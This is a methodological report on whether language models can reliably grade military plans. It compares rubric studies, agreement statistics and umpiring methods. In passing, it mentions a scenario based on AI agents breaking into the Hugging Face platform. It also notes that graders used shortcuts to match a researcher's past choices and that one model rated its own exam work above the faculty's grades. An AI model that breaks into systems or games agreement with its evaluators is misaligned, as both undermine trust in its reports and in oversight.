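A language model can reach different verdicts on the same text when only the answer format changes. In *LLM-as-evaluator in Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) studied business plans, which, like military plans, have no correct answer. They gave three OpenAI models the claim that one business model was better than another and asked for a yes or no, a rating out of five, or a probability. GPT-4o-mini almost always answered no, but its ratings and probabilities leaned towards agreeing with the claim. These models are now old, but a staff should still use one answer format for every plan it wants to compare.

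A request for an overall score, such as "Rate this plan from 0 to 100", also does not specify whether to score the plan's chance of success, its ideas or its writing. Camuffo and colleagues asked GPT-4o which of two business models was more likely to succeed, which was the better idea and which was better written. The answers to the first two questions were nearly identical, but asking about the writing shifted the result by 12 to 13 percentage points.

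Scoring by category narrows the question, but scoring one category can affect the score for another. The same researchers had GPT-4o score a business venture on ten qualities. Asking about all ten at once instead of one at a time moved the scores for one quality by about 15 points out of 100. Most other shifts were smaller, and changing the order of the qualities also moved some scores. A staff that wants separate judgements of supply and timing should probably ask for them in separate runs.

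Some evidence suggests that models judge better when they have two texts to compare. In *MENLO* (2025), a study of how native-sounding answers were in 47 languages, model graders matched people's preferences up to 18 percentage points more often when comparing two answers than when scoring each alone.

A forced choice can also produce a winner where there is hardly any difference. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6 percent of the verdicts differed from the same model's majority verdict on that pair, and one of the models favoured whichever answer came first. When the models scored the answers separately on a ten-point scale, the average gap between the two answers in a pair was only 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other. Yagubyan deliberately picked pairs of similar quality, so comparing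 a sound plan with a hopeless one should give steadier results, but a commander's last two options are often close.

Repeating the comparison helps. In Yagubyan's data, it took an average of 11 runs for the majority verdict to have a 95 percent chance of matching the verdict from all 50 runs. But forty plans make 780 pairs, so running each pair 11 times would take 8,580 comparisons. A staff would do better to remove the unacceptable plans with a checklist and use paired comparison only for the few that remain, comparing each pair in both orders and allowing ties.

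### Writing items that a grader can apply

The most detailed public checklist for military planning is in *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), from Scale AI, the company building Thunderforge. The paper tests how well models do mission analysis, the early step in which a staff defines the problem. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve staff documents, and 1,257 pass/fail items for grading the models' briefs.

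Each item had to test one thing visible in the brief, cite doctrine or a document as its basis, and make sense to a grader who had not read the documents. "Protect infrastructure and deter sabotage" therefore becomes two items. The experts could not write items about style or ask whether the brief was "complete". Doctrinal criteria such as feasibility and acceptability would also need to be split into specific items. A grader asked "Is the plan feasible?" is likely to give an overall impression, so the items would need to be questions an officer can check, such as "Does the plan provide fuel for the whole route?"

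The items carry different weights. A brief earns 9 points for each critical item, 5 for an important one and 2 for a useful detail. It loses 5 or 9 points for specific wrong moves, such as treating an intelligence assessment held with moderate confidence as a confirmed fact. The final score is

(points earned − points lost) / (all the points a brief could earn).

An invented rubric for the river crossing shows how weights affect a plan's score. It awards 9 points for naming another crossing site, 5 for keeping artillery in position throughout the crossing and 2 for giving the ambulances a route back. It deducts 9 if the plan treats the river's present level as certain. Plan A meets the first two requirements, forgets the ambulances and treats the river level as an assumption, so it scores (9 + 5) / 16 = 0.875. Plan B meets all three requirements but treats the low river level as certain,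 so it scores (16 − 9) / 16 = 0.44. Each plan gets three of the four items right, so they would tie if the items had equal weight.

The weights made almost no difference to the ranking of the twenty models that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested, because each model's score averaged hundreds of items over ten crises. They matter more for a single plan, but even with weights, many small strengths could offset a disastrous mistake. The researchers therefore report the number of critical wrong moves separately, and a staff could go further by making some items disqualifying.

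Rubric items about mistakes are easy to word badly. In this rubric, a "pass" on such an item meant that the plan made the mistake, which confused the people who graded a sample of the briefs. The researchers also had to correct thirteen items worded the opposite way. "The plan treats the river level as an assumption" is safer than "The plan treats the river level as certain", because a pass then always counts in the plan's favor.

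A checklist is especially useful for catching omissions, which critics tend to miss. An expert has already written down what the plan should contain, so the grader does not have to notice by itself that something is missing. In *MA-Bench*, about 60 percent of the requirements that the models failed were ones they had left out altogether.

The grader in *MA-Bench* sees only the brief and the rubric, not the source documents. This keeps it from substituting its own reading of the crisis for the experts'. But a brief that included a nonexistent tank battalion would lose no points if no rubric item dealt with tanks. A staff that grades this way still needs a critic to check the plan against the intelligence and the order from higher headquarters.

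An experiment with school examinations suggests that stating the expected answer in a rubric matters more than describing the point levels. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six model configurations grade answers to questions from Taiwanese national examinations. For twelve questions, Lin then removed parts of the rubric and had the same graders mark the same answers again. Lin measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that came from the answers rather than the choice of grader.

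Removing the criteria and point levels but keeping the official answer left reliability almost unchanged, at 0.888 compared with 0.880. When Lin removed the official answer as well, reliability fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 7.4 percent of full marks. Grading stayed reliable on questions the grader could solve itself, such as the mathematics problem, and worsened most on questions whose answers it could only have checked against the key.

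A military plan has no official answer, which makes it harder to grade. *MA-Bench* handles this by putting a small piece of the answer into each rubric item. One item lists the governments and the UN agency that a brief must name, so a brief that says "willing regional partners" instead fails that item. Each crisis has between 74 and 170 items, which take time to write, and a staff whose software drafts plans in a minute will not have a new set ready for each plan. The staff can write the items from the division's order before anyone drafts a plan, then use them for every draft.

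Lin's results are also a reason for caution about grading long prose. Scores for essays by the six configurations differed by no more than 4 percent of full marks, however detailed the rubric was. No human marker read the essays, so nobody knows whether they were equally good or the graders could not tell them apart. Staff would face the same uncertainty if a grader scored forty plans between 78 and 82.

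### WARBENCH's ten-point rubric

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, graded actual courses of action. They built 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945, removed the names of countries and places, and asked nine models what the commander should do. The grade for decision quality, which is the name they give to tactical merit, is a total out of ten:

| Category | Points | Lowest level | Highest level |
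|---|---|---|---|
| Target selection | 0 to 3 | Wrong priority targets | All priority targets identified |
| Resource allocation | 0 to 3 | Grossly inadequate forces | Optimal allocation |
| Timing | 0 to 2 | Poorly coordinated sequence | Optimal timing |
| Force preservation | 0 to 2 | No regard for the survival of friendly troops | Optimal protection |

Three models (GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, all of which were also being tested) scored each answer separately, and the researchers averaged the three totals and divided by ten. For compliance with the law of war, military law experts broke legal principles such as proportionality into checklists, which the same three models applied and decided by majority vote.

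Averaging and majority voting can both hide a dissenting grade. If three graders give a plan 7, 7 and 3, the average of 5.7 does not show that one of them saw a serious problem. On a yes-or-no legal item, a plan passes by majority vote when only one of the three notices that it endangers a hospital. A headquarters might prefer to send the plan to a lawyer whenever any grader raises a legal objection, and accept the extra false alarms.

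The rubric leaves much to the grader's judgment. "All priority targets identified" is a firm standard only if someone has listed the priority targets, and Li and colleagues deliberately used no prepared answers. There is also no outside measure of an "optimal" allocation. If Lin's result carries over from examinations, graders would disagree on these criteria.

Some important faults also don't clearly fit any of the four categories. In one scenario, government troops in a besieged capital must reopen a supply road that rebels overlook from a six-storey building. A crowded maternity hospital is directly behind the rebels, and there is a dust storm overhead. DeepSeek-V3.2 proposed faking a radio warning that attack helicopters were coming, then rushing tanks down the road. Li and colleagues point out that the rebels would know helicopters cannot attack in that storm. They also object that the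 plan turned 250 ordinary infantrymen into 125 sniper teams and told them to shoot at fuel cans on vehicles parked beside the hospital.

The legal checklist should catch the fuel cans. The mistake about the storm is the same kind as the infrared seeker on a cloudy day, and it does not clearly fall under targets, resources, timing or protection. One grader might deduct a point under timing and another might deduct nothing. The researchers do not report this plan's score, so a reader cannot tell whether the graders noticed the mistake. A fifth category, for whether the plan would work in the conditions described, would at least give graders a place to score it.

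### Graders with and without a checklist

Li and colleagues tested whether their legal checklists made a difference. They had five models judge whether answers to 27 of the scenarios complied with the law of war, once with the experts' checklists and once by free judgement, and compared the verdicts with those of human experts. With the checklists, the models agreed with the experts in 88.9 percent of cases on average, and their false-positive rate (the share of lawful decisions that they marked as violations) was 6.2 percent. With free judgement, agreement fell to 71.1 percent and the false-positive rate rose to 20.0 percent.

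The table converts each model's percentages into numbers of cases. The false-positive rates differ by multiples of 7.7 points, or one in 13, so 13 of the 27 decisions must have been lawful.

| Grader | Correct out of 27: checklist | Correct out of 27: free | False positives out of 13: checklist | False positives out of 13: free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 | 21 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 25 | 20 | 1 | 2 |
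| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | 19 | 1 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23 | 18 | 1 | 3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 23 | 18 | 1 | 3 |

The checklists helped every grader. With a checklist, the best and worst graders were only two cases apart out of 27, and each case is worth 3.7 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval for Claude's 25 correct verdicts runs from about 77 to 98 percent. A headquarters can't use these results to choose among the five models. The gain from the checklist is more convincing, at four or five cases for each grader. But all five graded the same 27 cases, so a few awkward ones could account for much of the gain.

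The table does not show how many violations the graders missed, but subtracting false positives from total errors gives an estimate. If 13 decisions were lawful, the other 14 were not. Claude with a checklist made two errors and no false positives, so it passed two unlawful decisions. On average, the five graders missed 2.2 of the 14 violations (16 percent) with a checklist and 5.2 (37 percent) without one. The low false-positive rate makes the graders look safer than they were, because it leaves out missed violations, which are usually the worse error for a commander.

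The researchers do not say whether the experts who supplied the correct verdicts had also written the checklists. If they had, the graders would have picked up some of those experts' own views from the checklists, and other lawyers might agree with the results less often.

The test also covered only legal compliance. Li and colleagues published no similar comparison for the ten-point score, so their 88.9 percent is not evidence that a model can judge whether a plan is tactically good. The law of war has written rules that experts can turn into questions, while much less is written down about how to judge whether a brigade has allocated its forces well.

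### How far may a grader depart from the rules?

Between a strict checklist and free judgement, a headquarters can let the grader adjust a score that a rule has set. Umpires of wargames have argued about this for two centuries. In the 1820s, the umpires of *Kriegsspiel*, the Prussian war game, settled each clash with tables and dice. By the 1870s, many had turned to their own judgement because the tables were too slow. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, borrowed the umpires' methods and tested them on models:

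- *Rigid*: a rulebook sets the result, and nobody judges anything.
- *Semi-Rigid*: the rulebook proposes a result, and the grader may adjust it within limits if it gives a reason.
- *Free*: the grader sets the standard itself.
- *Panel*: four models from different developers each rule as a Free grader would, and the median counts.

Epstein considers the usual setup, in which a model reads a rubric and then picks a score, closest to Free. On that view, *WARBENCH*'s ten-point score gives its graders more freedom than the word "rubric" suggests, and its legal checklists give them less.

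The experiment used 378 actions from nine runs of a scripted game. For each action, the player states the odds of success and gives arguments for and against. An umpire turns these into a target number and a bonus, and the action succeeds if the roll of a 20-sided die plus the bonus reaches the target. Epstein kept every action and roll the same and changed only the umpire, so any change in an outcome came from the umpire.

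In one action, the player claims a 60 percent chance of success, and the die shows 10. Under the rulebook, the target is (100 − 60) / 5 + 1 = 9 and the roll gets a bonus of 2, so the action succeeds with a total of 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruling freely on the same action, sets the target at 12 and gives no bonus, so the action fails. Before the roll, the action had a 70 percent chance of success under the rulebook and 45 percent under Gemini's ruling.

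Epstein then had two models rule on all the actions again. The share of outcomes that a grader changes when it grades the same items a second time is its *noise floor*:

| Grader | Semi-Rigid | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9 percent | 15.9 percent |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1 percent | 13.5 percent |

Given no new information, Claude reversed about 60 of the 378 outcomes under the Free method and about 11 under Semi-Rigid. A grader with a starting number can be expected to vary less than one without, as Epstein acknowledges, but the size of the difference is useful. The graders did not become more consistent simply by copying the rulebook. Under Semi-Rigid, Gemini kept the rulebook's target in 92.9 percent of its rulings and Claude in only 16.4 percent, yet Claude was more consistent.

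The noise floor also changes how to read a disagreement between models. Replacing Claude with Gemini under the Free method changed 17.5 percent of outcomes, but two graders with no real difference between them would still disagree on about 14.7 percent, the average of their noise floors. That leaves only 2.8 points for the change of model. The corresponding figure under Semi-Rigid was 3.3 points, and nine games are too few to be sure of either. A staff that gets different grades from two models should therefore run each model again before looking for an explanation.

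*WARBENCH* shows why a published score needs this figure. Li and colleagues report that letting models reason before they answered raised decision quality by 0.02 on average, a fifth of a point on the ten-point rubric. Averaging over 136 scenarios removes some of the random variation, but they report no repeat grading, so it is hard to know whether the improvement is larger than the variation from grading the same answers again.

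A grader can score consistently and still be wrong. In this game, the rulebook bases the target on the player's own stated odds, so an overconfident player gets an easier target. The Semi-Rigid method was consistent partly because it anchored on those odds. The Naval War College's version of rigid umpiring, which Epstein cites, uses tables built from independent data, and a headquarters should do the same. In the invented river crossing, a program could calculate that the column needs three hours to clear the bridges when the plan allows two and a half, and set the timing score at 0 of 2. The grader could raise the score to 1 if the plan provides a ferry for the last vehicles, as long as it records that reason.

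The experiment does not show which rulings were right, because there was no correct answer to compare them with and no human umpire ruled on the same actions. All nine games also used one scenario, about the investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into the Hugging Face platform in July 2026, which is very different from a brigade attack. Epstein calls the extension from this game to ordinary rubric grading "an argument and not a result".

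### What a panel hides

The panel changed the outcomes of 40 of the 378 actions, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. Because these changes mostly offset each other, the number of successes rose only from 271 under the rulebook to 279 under the panel. Epstein did not run the panel twice, so some of the 40 changes may have been random. A headquarters that replaces its grader should compare the verdicts plan by plan, because the overall pass rate can stay the same while different plans reach the commander.

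The panel's outcome differed from the rulebook's in 9.1 percent of rulings where its four members gave similar odds, and in 10.5 percent of those where their odds were far apart. Epstein had expected a larger gap, because widely spread odds presumably marked a hard case whose outcome was more likely to change. Departing from the rulebook is an imperfect sign of instability, though, so a wide spread might still predict which rulings the panel would reverse in a second run.

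The panel's members could also answer "not sure", which the software recorded whenever a model put its confidence below 0.4. This never happened in 1,511 rulings. The lowest confidence was 0.56, and the average was 0.76. Camuffo and colleagues sensibly advise researchers to let a grader answer "cannot judge", but a staff can't assume that the model will ever do so. A verdict that changes when the grader runs again is a more practical sign of doubt, and plans with such verdicts can go to an officer.

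A staff that combines several graders' marks for a plan should work out each grader's total before taking the median. When Epstein combined four models' rulings on actions, it first took the median target and the median bonus separately, which gave a different ruling from the median of the overall odds in 307 of 378 cases. On one action, the models' targets ranged from 11 to 17, but the models that set the lowest and highest targets both gave the action a 65 percent chance, because the first added a bonus of 3 and the second a bonus of 9. The other two models' rulings came to 50 and 75 percent.

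### What a grading record should state

Epstein proposes publishing an "adjudication statement" with every machine-graded evaluation to make such problems visible. The table adapts the statement's eight entries to a plan, using invented details for the river crossing.

| What to record | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| The method: how far the grader may depart from the rubric, and whether it may abstain | A program sets the fuel and timing scores. The grader may change each by one point, with a reason. "Cannot judge" sends the item to an officer. |
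| The grader: exact model version, settings and surrounding software | Version number and date of the run; default settings; one request per plan, with no access to tools |
| The rubric's full text and the order of its items | 40 items, attached, in the same order for every plan |
| Agreement with another grader | A second developer's model gave a different verdict on 5 of the 40 items |
| The grader's share of the score | 55 of 100 points; ordinary software sets the other 45 |
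| The human audit | Two officers graded 12 items without seeing the model's verdicts and disagreed with it on 2 |
| The number of items behind the conclusion | The plan failed because of one item, the missing second crossing site |
| The noise floor | 3 of the 40 verdicts changed in a second run |

The grader's share of the score limits how much a bad grader can distort it. If the grader controls 15 percent of the available points, replacing it can change a plan's total by at most that amount, although even a small change can raise a plan above a pass mark.

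An officer can decide which conclusions to check by counting the items behind each one. The game had produced four published findings, and Epstein tested whether they held under different umpires. One finding that depended on 190 rulings held in all nine games on every umpire's first run, and a repeat run overturned it in only one game. Another depended on 15 rulings, and the number of games that supported it changed under four of the six AI umpires and in every repeat run. In the invented record, the verdict depends on one item, so an officer can settle it in a few minutes by looking in the plan for a second crossing site.

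Most of these entries take little effort if the staff makes them at the time. Epstein filled in the statement for the experiment itself and had to report that the models' exact versions and settings were missing and that there had been no human audit. People can still carry out the audit, but developers change the models behind a product name, so without a version number the staff may never be able to run the same grader again.

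## Checking the model's grades against experienced officers

The audit in the invented grading record, where two officers marked 12 items, would catch a badly broken grader. A headquarters that wants to sort hundreds of plans by a model's grades needs a larger test, in which officers and the model grade the same plans separately and the staff measures how closely the grades match.

### Setting up the comparison

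The sample has to include bad plans. If a staff uses 100 plans the commander has already approved, a grader that passes everything will agree with the officers almost every time. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a test of how models recognise and respond to danger when they control machines such as robots, used a better mix. The researchers drew 400 responses from all the models they tested, and experts failed 207 of them.

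To get bad plans, a staff can use drafts that reviewers rejected or plant faults in sound plans. Some of the bad plans should be well written but contain one serious error, since almost any grader can reject a hopeless plan. The sample should also cover several missions, because a hundred versions of one river crossing would test the grader on only one problem.

At least two officers should grade every plan, each working alone and using the same order, intelligence and rubric that the model was given. With only one officer, the staff can't tell whether a disagreement comes from the model's error or from that officer's taste. The officers should not see the model's scores before grading, because someone who knows that the model gave a plan 85 may look for reasons to agree.

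Hiding who wrote each plan also helps. In *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026), eight faculty members in three panels gave four commercial models the oral examination that the college's senior officers take. All eight knew they were examining software. An examiner who was only an occasional user of such models gave higher ratings than expected, while frequent users gave below-average ratings. Eight people are too few to rule out chance, but Boyce and colleagues suggest that future examiners grade anonymous transcripts.

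The panels also gave different grades. Gemini got an A minus from the first, a B plus from the second and a lower grade from the third. But each panel asked its own follow-up questions and heard different answers, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the examiners. Officers who grade written plans can avoid this problem by all reading the same text.

After the officers have graded the plans alone, the staff should calculate how closely their grades agree. Only then should the officers discuss their differences and settle on one verdict per plan. The experts in *EmbodiSafety* followed this order. Five models then graded the same responses as the experts, and GPT-5 came closest to the experts' final verdicts. In one part of the test, GPT-5 passed only 3 of the 51 responses that the experts had failed.

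Comparing a model's grades with those two officers agree on after discussion gives the model an advantage, though. The officers' separate grades both contain mistakes, such as from misreading a page, and discussion removes some of them. The model can therefore match the agreed grades more often than the officers first matched each other, even if it is no better at grading than either officer. It is fairer to compare the model with each officer's first grades as well.

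*Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), which tested four models on 70 research proposals, used another sensible yardstick: it compared each model and each individual reviewer with the combined scores of a human panel. A staff that copies this should leave a reviewer's own grade out of the panel's average when judging that reviewer, because including it would inflate their agreement with the panel.

The staff will probably reword the rubric when it sees where the model and the officers disagree. It should set aside some of the graded plans for a second test, because the new wording will do well on the plans that prompted it. It should also do this if it tries five models and picks the best, since part of that model's lead may be luck.

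### Counting agreement

In an invented example, an officer and a model each accept or reject the same 100 plans.

| | Model accepts | Model rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer accepts | 70 | 8 | 78 |
| Officer rejects | 14 | 8 | 22 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

*Percent agreement* is the share of plans on which the model and the officer give the same verdict, here 70 + 8 = 78 percent. A program that accepted every plan without reading it would also score 78 percent, because the officer accepted 78 of the 100 plans.

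*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by removing the agreement that two graders would reach by chance. The officer accepts 78 percent of plans and the model accepts 84 percent. If their verdicts had nothing to do with each other, both would accept 0.78 × 0.84 = 65.5 percent of plans and both would reject 0.22 × 0.16 = 3.5 percent, so they would agree on 69 percent. The formula is

kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

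Kappa here is (0.78 − 0.69) / (1 − 0.69) = 0.29. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance, which is what the program that accepts everything would get. A widely used scale labels values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", but this model accepted 14 of the 22 plans that the officer rejected, which few commanders would find acceptable. The estimate is also imprecise. With 100 plans, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.51.

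Both measures depend on how many bad plans are in the sample. Suppose the model's habits stay the same, so that it rejects 36 percent of the plans the officer rejects and 10 percent of those the officer accepts. Only the mix of plans changes:

| Plans the officer rejects | Percent agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 100 | 87 | 0.16 |
| 22 of 100 | 78 | 0.29 |
| 50 of 100 | 63 | 0.26 |

Agreement is highest when very few of the plans are bad. A report on a grader should therefore include the full table of verdicts, so that readers can see what share of the bad plans the grader caught. Comparing kappas from two tests with very different mixes of good and bad plans is also risky.

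When the grades are scores instead of verdicts, the usual measure is a *rank correlation*, which shows how closely two graders agree on the order of the plans. Spearman's version ranks the plans by each grader's scores and measures how closely the two sets of ranks match. Kendall's version looks at every pair of plans and takes the share that the graders put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It usually gives a lower number than Spearman's. Both run from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one.

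A model can rank plans much as an officer does and still pass plans the officer would fail. For example, an officer scores five plans 80, 70, 60, 50 and 40, and a model scores them 95, 90, 92, 85 and 80. Their rankings differ only in the order of the second and third plans, so Spearman's correlation is 0.9 and Kendall's is 0.8. But if the pass mark is 75, the officer passes one plan and the model passes all five. A rank correlation is enough if the staff only wants to know which plans to read first, but if the score decides whether a plan goes forward, the staff also has to compare the pass/fail verdicts.

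### The nearest military evidence

In *SALUTE*, Park, In and colleagues (2026) ran the closest military test of this kind. The researchers, from Korea University and the defence company Hanwha Systems, wrote questions, such as what preventive maintenance is for, from US doctrine and defence news. The model GPT-OSS-120B graded the answers for correctness, completeness, relevance and overall quality, using a reference answer to each question.

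To check the grader, two people with defence experience scored three models' answers to 100 of the questions on the same four criteria. The researchers averaged the two people's scores and compared the averages with the grader's scores. Both put the answers in a similar order, with Spearman's correlation between 0.78 and 0.82 for the three models and Kendall's between 0.69 and 0.73.

These answers to questions were much easier to grade than plans would be, because graders had reference answers. Some were also easy to tell apart. In one published example, one model answered fully, a second disputed the question's premise, and a third declined to answer without more information. A grader can rank those three without much military judgement. Ranking forty draft plans for a river crossing from the same software could be harder, because they may all look competent.

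Park and colleagues don't report how far the two evaluators agreed with each other on these answers, so we can't tell whether 0.8 is close to the best a grader could do. The correlations also wouldn't show whether the model scored consistently higher or lower than the people, and the published averages suggest it may have. Its average scores for correctness were 5 to 9 points out of 100 higher than theirs, and its average scores for relevance were 9 to 11 points lower. The model's averages cover all 2,638 questions and the people's cover only 100, so the differences could come from the questions. If the model does grade differently, the two gaps partly cancel out in the overall average, which is a good reason to compare each category separately.

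A direct test would have officers and a model grade the same courses of action for tactical merit. The closest public military work is SALUTE, WARBENCH, *MA-Bench* and the Air Force's sprints, but none of them included such a test. WARBENCH's 27-case comparison with human experts covered only the law of war, *MA-Bench* covers only mission analysis, and people did the rating in the Air Force's sprints.

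A headquarters may have run such a test without publishing it. Park and colleagues looked for military benchmarks to use and found that most were closed. One Army test suite is kept secret so that its questions stay out of models' training data. Another, on the work of the Joint Staff, is open only to eligible government and allied personnel.

The War College faculty graded models, whereas a headquarters needs to test how well models grade. In one session, though, the faculty asked Gemini to grade itself. It gave itself two As and an A minus, while the faculty gave it two Bs and a B plus. This was only one examination, and a model may grade its own work differently from other work. Boyce and colleagues also suggest having a model grade the transcripts alongside the faculty, which would produce more useful data.

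### Where models match experts

Researchers have compared models with experts more carefully in other professions. For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI collected 1,100 realistic questions in law and finance. A professional wrote a rubric for each question, with 10 to 30 items that an answer either meets or does not. The rules for writing items were much like those of *MA-Bench*.

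The researchers then took 101 of the questions and had two experts and three models mark the same answers, item by item. They calculated kappa between each model and each expert and averaged the two figures:

| Grader | Average kappa with the experts |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 |
| The other expert | 0.589 |

Two of the models agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. On a second measure of agreement, macro F1, the experts scored slightly higher than the models (0.813 versus about 0.80), so the results don't show that the models graded better than people. For this task, the models were roughly interchangeable with a second expert, and the researchers chose o4-mini because it was cheaper.

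The experts' own agreement was far from perfect. If graders mark half of all items as met, a kappa of 0.6 means that two qualified people using a carefully written rubric give different marks on about one item in five. Officers marking a plan would probably agree no more often.

### Where they don't

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models the harder task of choosing the better of two AI safety research proposals. Like a military plan, such a proposal sets out how to reach a goal and has no answer key, so the researchers used experienced people's preferences as the standard.

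Baig and colleagues had ten AI safety researchers score 135 proposals that a model had written. Four of the ten scored each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing their differences with a partner. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident about both and had scored them at least two points apart. In 77 percent of comparisons, that researcher's choice matched the scores of people who had not taken part in the same discussion.

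The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices on 60 percent of the pairs, and the worst model matched 41 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent. With only 92 pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so Fable 5 was just above chance and the other models were indistinguishable from guessing. Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

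A reader of the *TASTE* announcement on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor Fable 5 had a fair chance to think. The reader estimated that people had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and said that Fable 5 used little text to reason and could not search the web. The study gives this objection some support, since Fable 5 improved from 48 to 60 percent when the researchers raised its reasoning effort from low to maximum. But it was the only one of the five models in that part of the study that consistently improved with more effort. Ten minutes would be far too short for a 30-page plan, and if a staff rushes its officers, their grades will reflect haste as well as judgement.

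The scientists in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) also compared research ideas. On feasibility, which military reviewers also assess, the best ready-made grading model matched the scientists' preferences on 53 percent of pairs, and a research agent built on o4-mini matched them on 41 percent. A small model that the researchers trained on scientists' ratings reached 62 percent in both biology and social science. Training on officers' ratings might help in the same way, but it would require a large collection of graded plans, which few headquarters are likely to have.

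### Why the results differ

Kappa allows a rough comparison of the two main studies. Since guessing gives 50 percent in a choice between two proposals, the experts' 77 percent in TASTE corresponds to a kappa of (0.77 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.54, close to the experts' 0.59 in PRBench. The best model's 60 percent in TASTE corresponds to a kappa of only 0.20, compared with about 0.60 in PRBench.

PRBench's rubric explains the gap better than differences in model ability do. The graders that matched the experts in PRBench, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, are much older than Fable 5, but a lawyer had already done most of the judging by deciding which points a good answer must contain. The models only had to find those points. In TASTE, the model had to decide for itself what makes a proposal good and how much each quality counts, even when it had the scoring guide that the researchers used. WARBENCH's legal test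 supports this explanation, because the same graders agreed with experts more often when they had a checklist.

People find open judgement difficult too. Before TASTE's researchers discussed the proposals, they agreed with colleagues outside their own pair only 53 percent of the time, which is close to chance. Discussion alone did not raise the figure, which was 49 percent afterwards. Agreement reached 68 percent only for judgements that people had both discussed and marked as strongly confident, and these were fewer than a fifth of the total. A staff should therefore have its officers record their confidence in every grade, and should expect to discard many grades.

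Agreement also depends on how far apart the proposals are in quality. When Baig and colleagues kept only pairs that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, agreement rose from 68 to 83 percent, though fewer than 20 pairs remained. It rose by the same 15 points in a larger set of pairs that answered different questions. The published test therefore contains mostly clear cases, and the models still did badly on them. For two plans of nearly equal merit, officers might not agree with each other often enough for their judgments to be used to test a model.

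Baig and colleagues also found that the models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered its motivating question, although the instructions said not to focus on this. This weakness could affect military use. Fable 5 was right on 69 percent of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. Its overall score of 60 percent implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that answered the same question. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

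A staff choosing between courses of action always compares plans for the same mission. Fit with the mission is a proper test of a military plan, so this habit would do less harm here than it did in TASTE. But it could lead a model to prefer a plan that closely repeats the commander's wording over one that would work better. A staff can test for this by rewording some of the plans and checking whether the model's preference changes.

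When officers disagree with each other, the reasons can show what to fix. Baig and colleagues recorded the paired discussions and sorted the disagreements by cause:

| Cause | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about what would work | 23 percent |
| Different weights on importance, practicality and novelty | 21 percent |
| One person misread the proposal | 17 percent |
| One person did not know of relevant earlier work | 9 percent |
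| Both people found the text confusing | 6 percent |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered its question | 5 percent |
| Other | 19 percent |

Officers can quickly clear up a misreading. If they weigh speed and casualties differently, the commander can settle this by putting the weights into the rubric. But if two officers expect the enemy to act differently, discussion or a better rubric may not resolve the disagreement. When the model's grade matches only one of theirs, the staff can't identify it as a mistake, so they should count those plans separately.

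### Two graders can agree and both be wrong

Agreement between graders shows *reliability*, meaning that different graders give the same answer, but not *validity*, meaning that the answer is correct. Two officers and a model could all accept the invented river crossing because none of them noticed that the enemy controls the dam and can release enough water to wash away the bridges.

This risk is serious when a whole organisation shares an assumption. In 2013, Central Command's planners assumed that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban. Officers from that command would probably have given a high grade to a plan based on that assumption. A model that agreed with them would have looked well validated, and correctly rejecting the plan would have lowered its kappa. At least one of the officers who grade the sample should therefore come from outside the command that wrote the plans.

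Agreement between officers is also a poor target when it is low. If two officers' grades have a kappa of only 0.3, a model that reaches 0.29 with an officer agrees about as well as a second officer would, but the commander can't rely much on either one's grades. The staff should improve the rubric before looking for a better model.

A model's agreement with officers can rise without its judgement improving. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of the researchers' earlier choices, the models often used shortcuts, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher liked. Similarly, a grader shown one colonel's past grades could learn that the colonel dislikes night crossings. Its kappa would rise, but it would misgrade plans in which a night crossing was the right choice.

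To find out which grade is right, the staff needs evidence that does not come from either grader. Officers can plant faults in a plan, so that they know it is unsound. A third officer can also rule on disagreements after reading both sets of reasons, without being told which came from the model.

In the 100-plan example, the officer and the model disagreed on 22 plans. Suppose the third officer finds that the model was right to reject 5 of the 8 plans that only it rejected, and that the first officer was right to reject 11 of the 14 that only he or she rejected. The first officer was then right on 14 of the disputed plans and the model on 8. If both were right on all 78 plans where they agreed, the first officer was right on 92 plans in total and the model on 86, a much smaller gap than one might expect from the kappa of 0.29.

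That calculation assumes the agreed verdicts were correct. The third officer should also examine some of the 70 plans that both accepted, because a fault that both missed would not show up in any measure of agreement. If 7 of those plans are unsound, the totals fall to 85 and 79.

Results from wargames, simulations and exercises can provide further evidence, but no single result settles whether a grade was right, because an enemy blunder or an unforeseeable storm can make a poor plan succeed or a good one fail. A staff would need results from many plans to tell whether those the model graded highly tended to do better.

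## Leniency, severity and other errors in the scores

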